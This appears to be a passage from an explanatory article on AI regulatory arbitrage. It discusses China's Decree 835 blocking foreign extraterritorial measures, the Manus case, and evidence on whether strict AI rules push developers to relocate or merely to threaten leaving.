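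Decree 835 covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Officials can identify such a measure, forbid compliance with it and put offenders on a "malicious entity list". Companies that suffer losses can sue for damages. The commerce ministry has since issued its first blocking order, against American sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes the decrees as mostly an expansion of powers China had built up since 2020. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026)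 points out one novelty, which is that Decree 835 expressly affirms China's own jurisdiction abroad.

These rules can create a true conflict of laws. Suppose the United States orders an American AI company with a subsidiary in Shanghai to stop serving a Chinese customer, and China forbids the subsidiary to obey. Geoblocking would not help, because it would cut off the customer, which China has forbidden. A developer with no staff, assets or sales in China could ignore the prohibition, much as Clearview ignored its European fines. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so for now the decrees probably matter more to chip makers and cloud companies that do business there.

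### Arbitrage as a game

Manus's move was a form of regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse such moves as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate, and each company then complies or evades. If companies evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company can also leave the market. Companies are more likely to comply if evasion costs more than compliance, or if they fear that evasion will provoke harsher rules.

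When several countries are involved, companies can play governments off against one another. *AI regulation* (2025), the academic article behind this account, describes the main trade-off as one between arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies can look for the lightest rules if governments tolerate differences, but may have to build separate products or abandon some markets if each government insists on its own rules. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that countries will soon agree on common rules or follow Europe's. They expect each country to insist on independence where it matters most, such as in computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere.

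The Manus case fits the sequence well, since the company evaded China's controls, China extended its reach and the company gave in. But it is poor evidence on whether safety rules drive developers away, because China was controlling who could own the technology, not how safely the agent behaved. China also took no public action when Manus moved to Singapore, and intervened only after an American company had bought it. The case doesn't show that a safety regulator could bring a developer back either, because few such regulators can stop a chief executive from leaving the country.

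### Do strict AI rules drive developers away?

Both opponents and supporters of regulation have predicted that AI developers will move to countries with looser rules. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight, a claim that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which favours regulating AI through companies that rent out computing power, raises the concern that developers might move their businesses, or just their computing, to countries with lower standards. No public data appear to measure how often either happens.

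Companies very rarely seem to move their headquarters because of an AI rule. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that he would move X from San Francisco to Texas, but he mainly blamed a California law about pupils' gender identity, and xAI stayed in California. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by appliedAI, a German industry initiative, 16% said they were considering giving up AI or leaving the EU because of the planned AI Act. That is a substantial share, but they answered before the Act was final, and considering a move does not commit a company to making one.

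Moving training is easier than moving a company, but there is little sign that developers move it to escape safety or copyright rules. In the best-documented example, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia to use advanced Nvidia chips, which American export controls kept out of China. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can find ways around the EU AI Act by changing locations, despite the Act's reach abroad, but the existence of a loophole does not show that companies are moving to use it.

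Companies withdraw products more often because they can easily reverse the decision, as several did in Europe. Permanent exits are rarer. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google and Meta, which they say left China to avoid its censorship laws. Google did withdraw its search engine in 2010, but China had blocked Facebook the year before, so Meta is a weak example of a company choosing to leave.

The easiest response for a company is to threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened several offices there. In August 2024 it warned that California's first frontier safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, and the leading developers stayed even after he signed a later one, SB 53.

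The warnings may have had an effect even though the companies stayed. If a government weakens a law because it believes a threat to leave, nobody has to move, so a count of relocations would not show that the threat worked. Such a count would also leave out founders who choose a different country from the start. Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, including that the bill covered only the largest models, so it is hard to say how much the warning influenced him.

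Still, most developers have good reasons to accept stricter rules. Customers, engineers, investors and computing power are concentrated in a few places, and a developer cannot escape a rule by moving if the rule applies wherever its model is sold. Manus itself went where the investors and customers were. It also relied partly on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

Governments can also make it harder for companies to leave. Around the time of the Manus decision, Chinese agencies told the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun not to accept American investment without clearance, according to Quartz (2026). *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that some start-ups with Chinese founders dropped plans to move abroad. Manus may now partly return to China. It has considered a joint venture incorporated there, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock market listing in 2027 at the earliest,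 according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).
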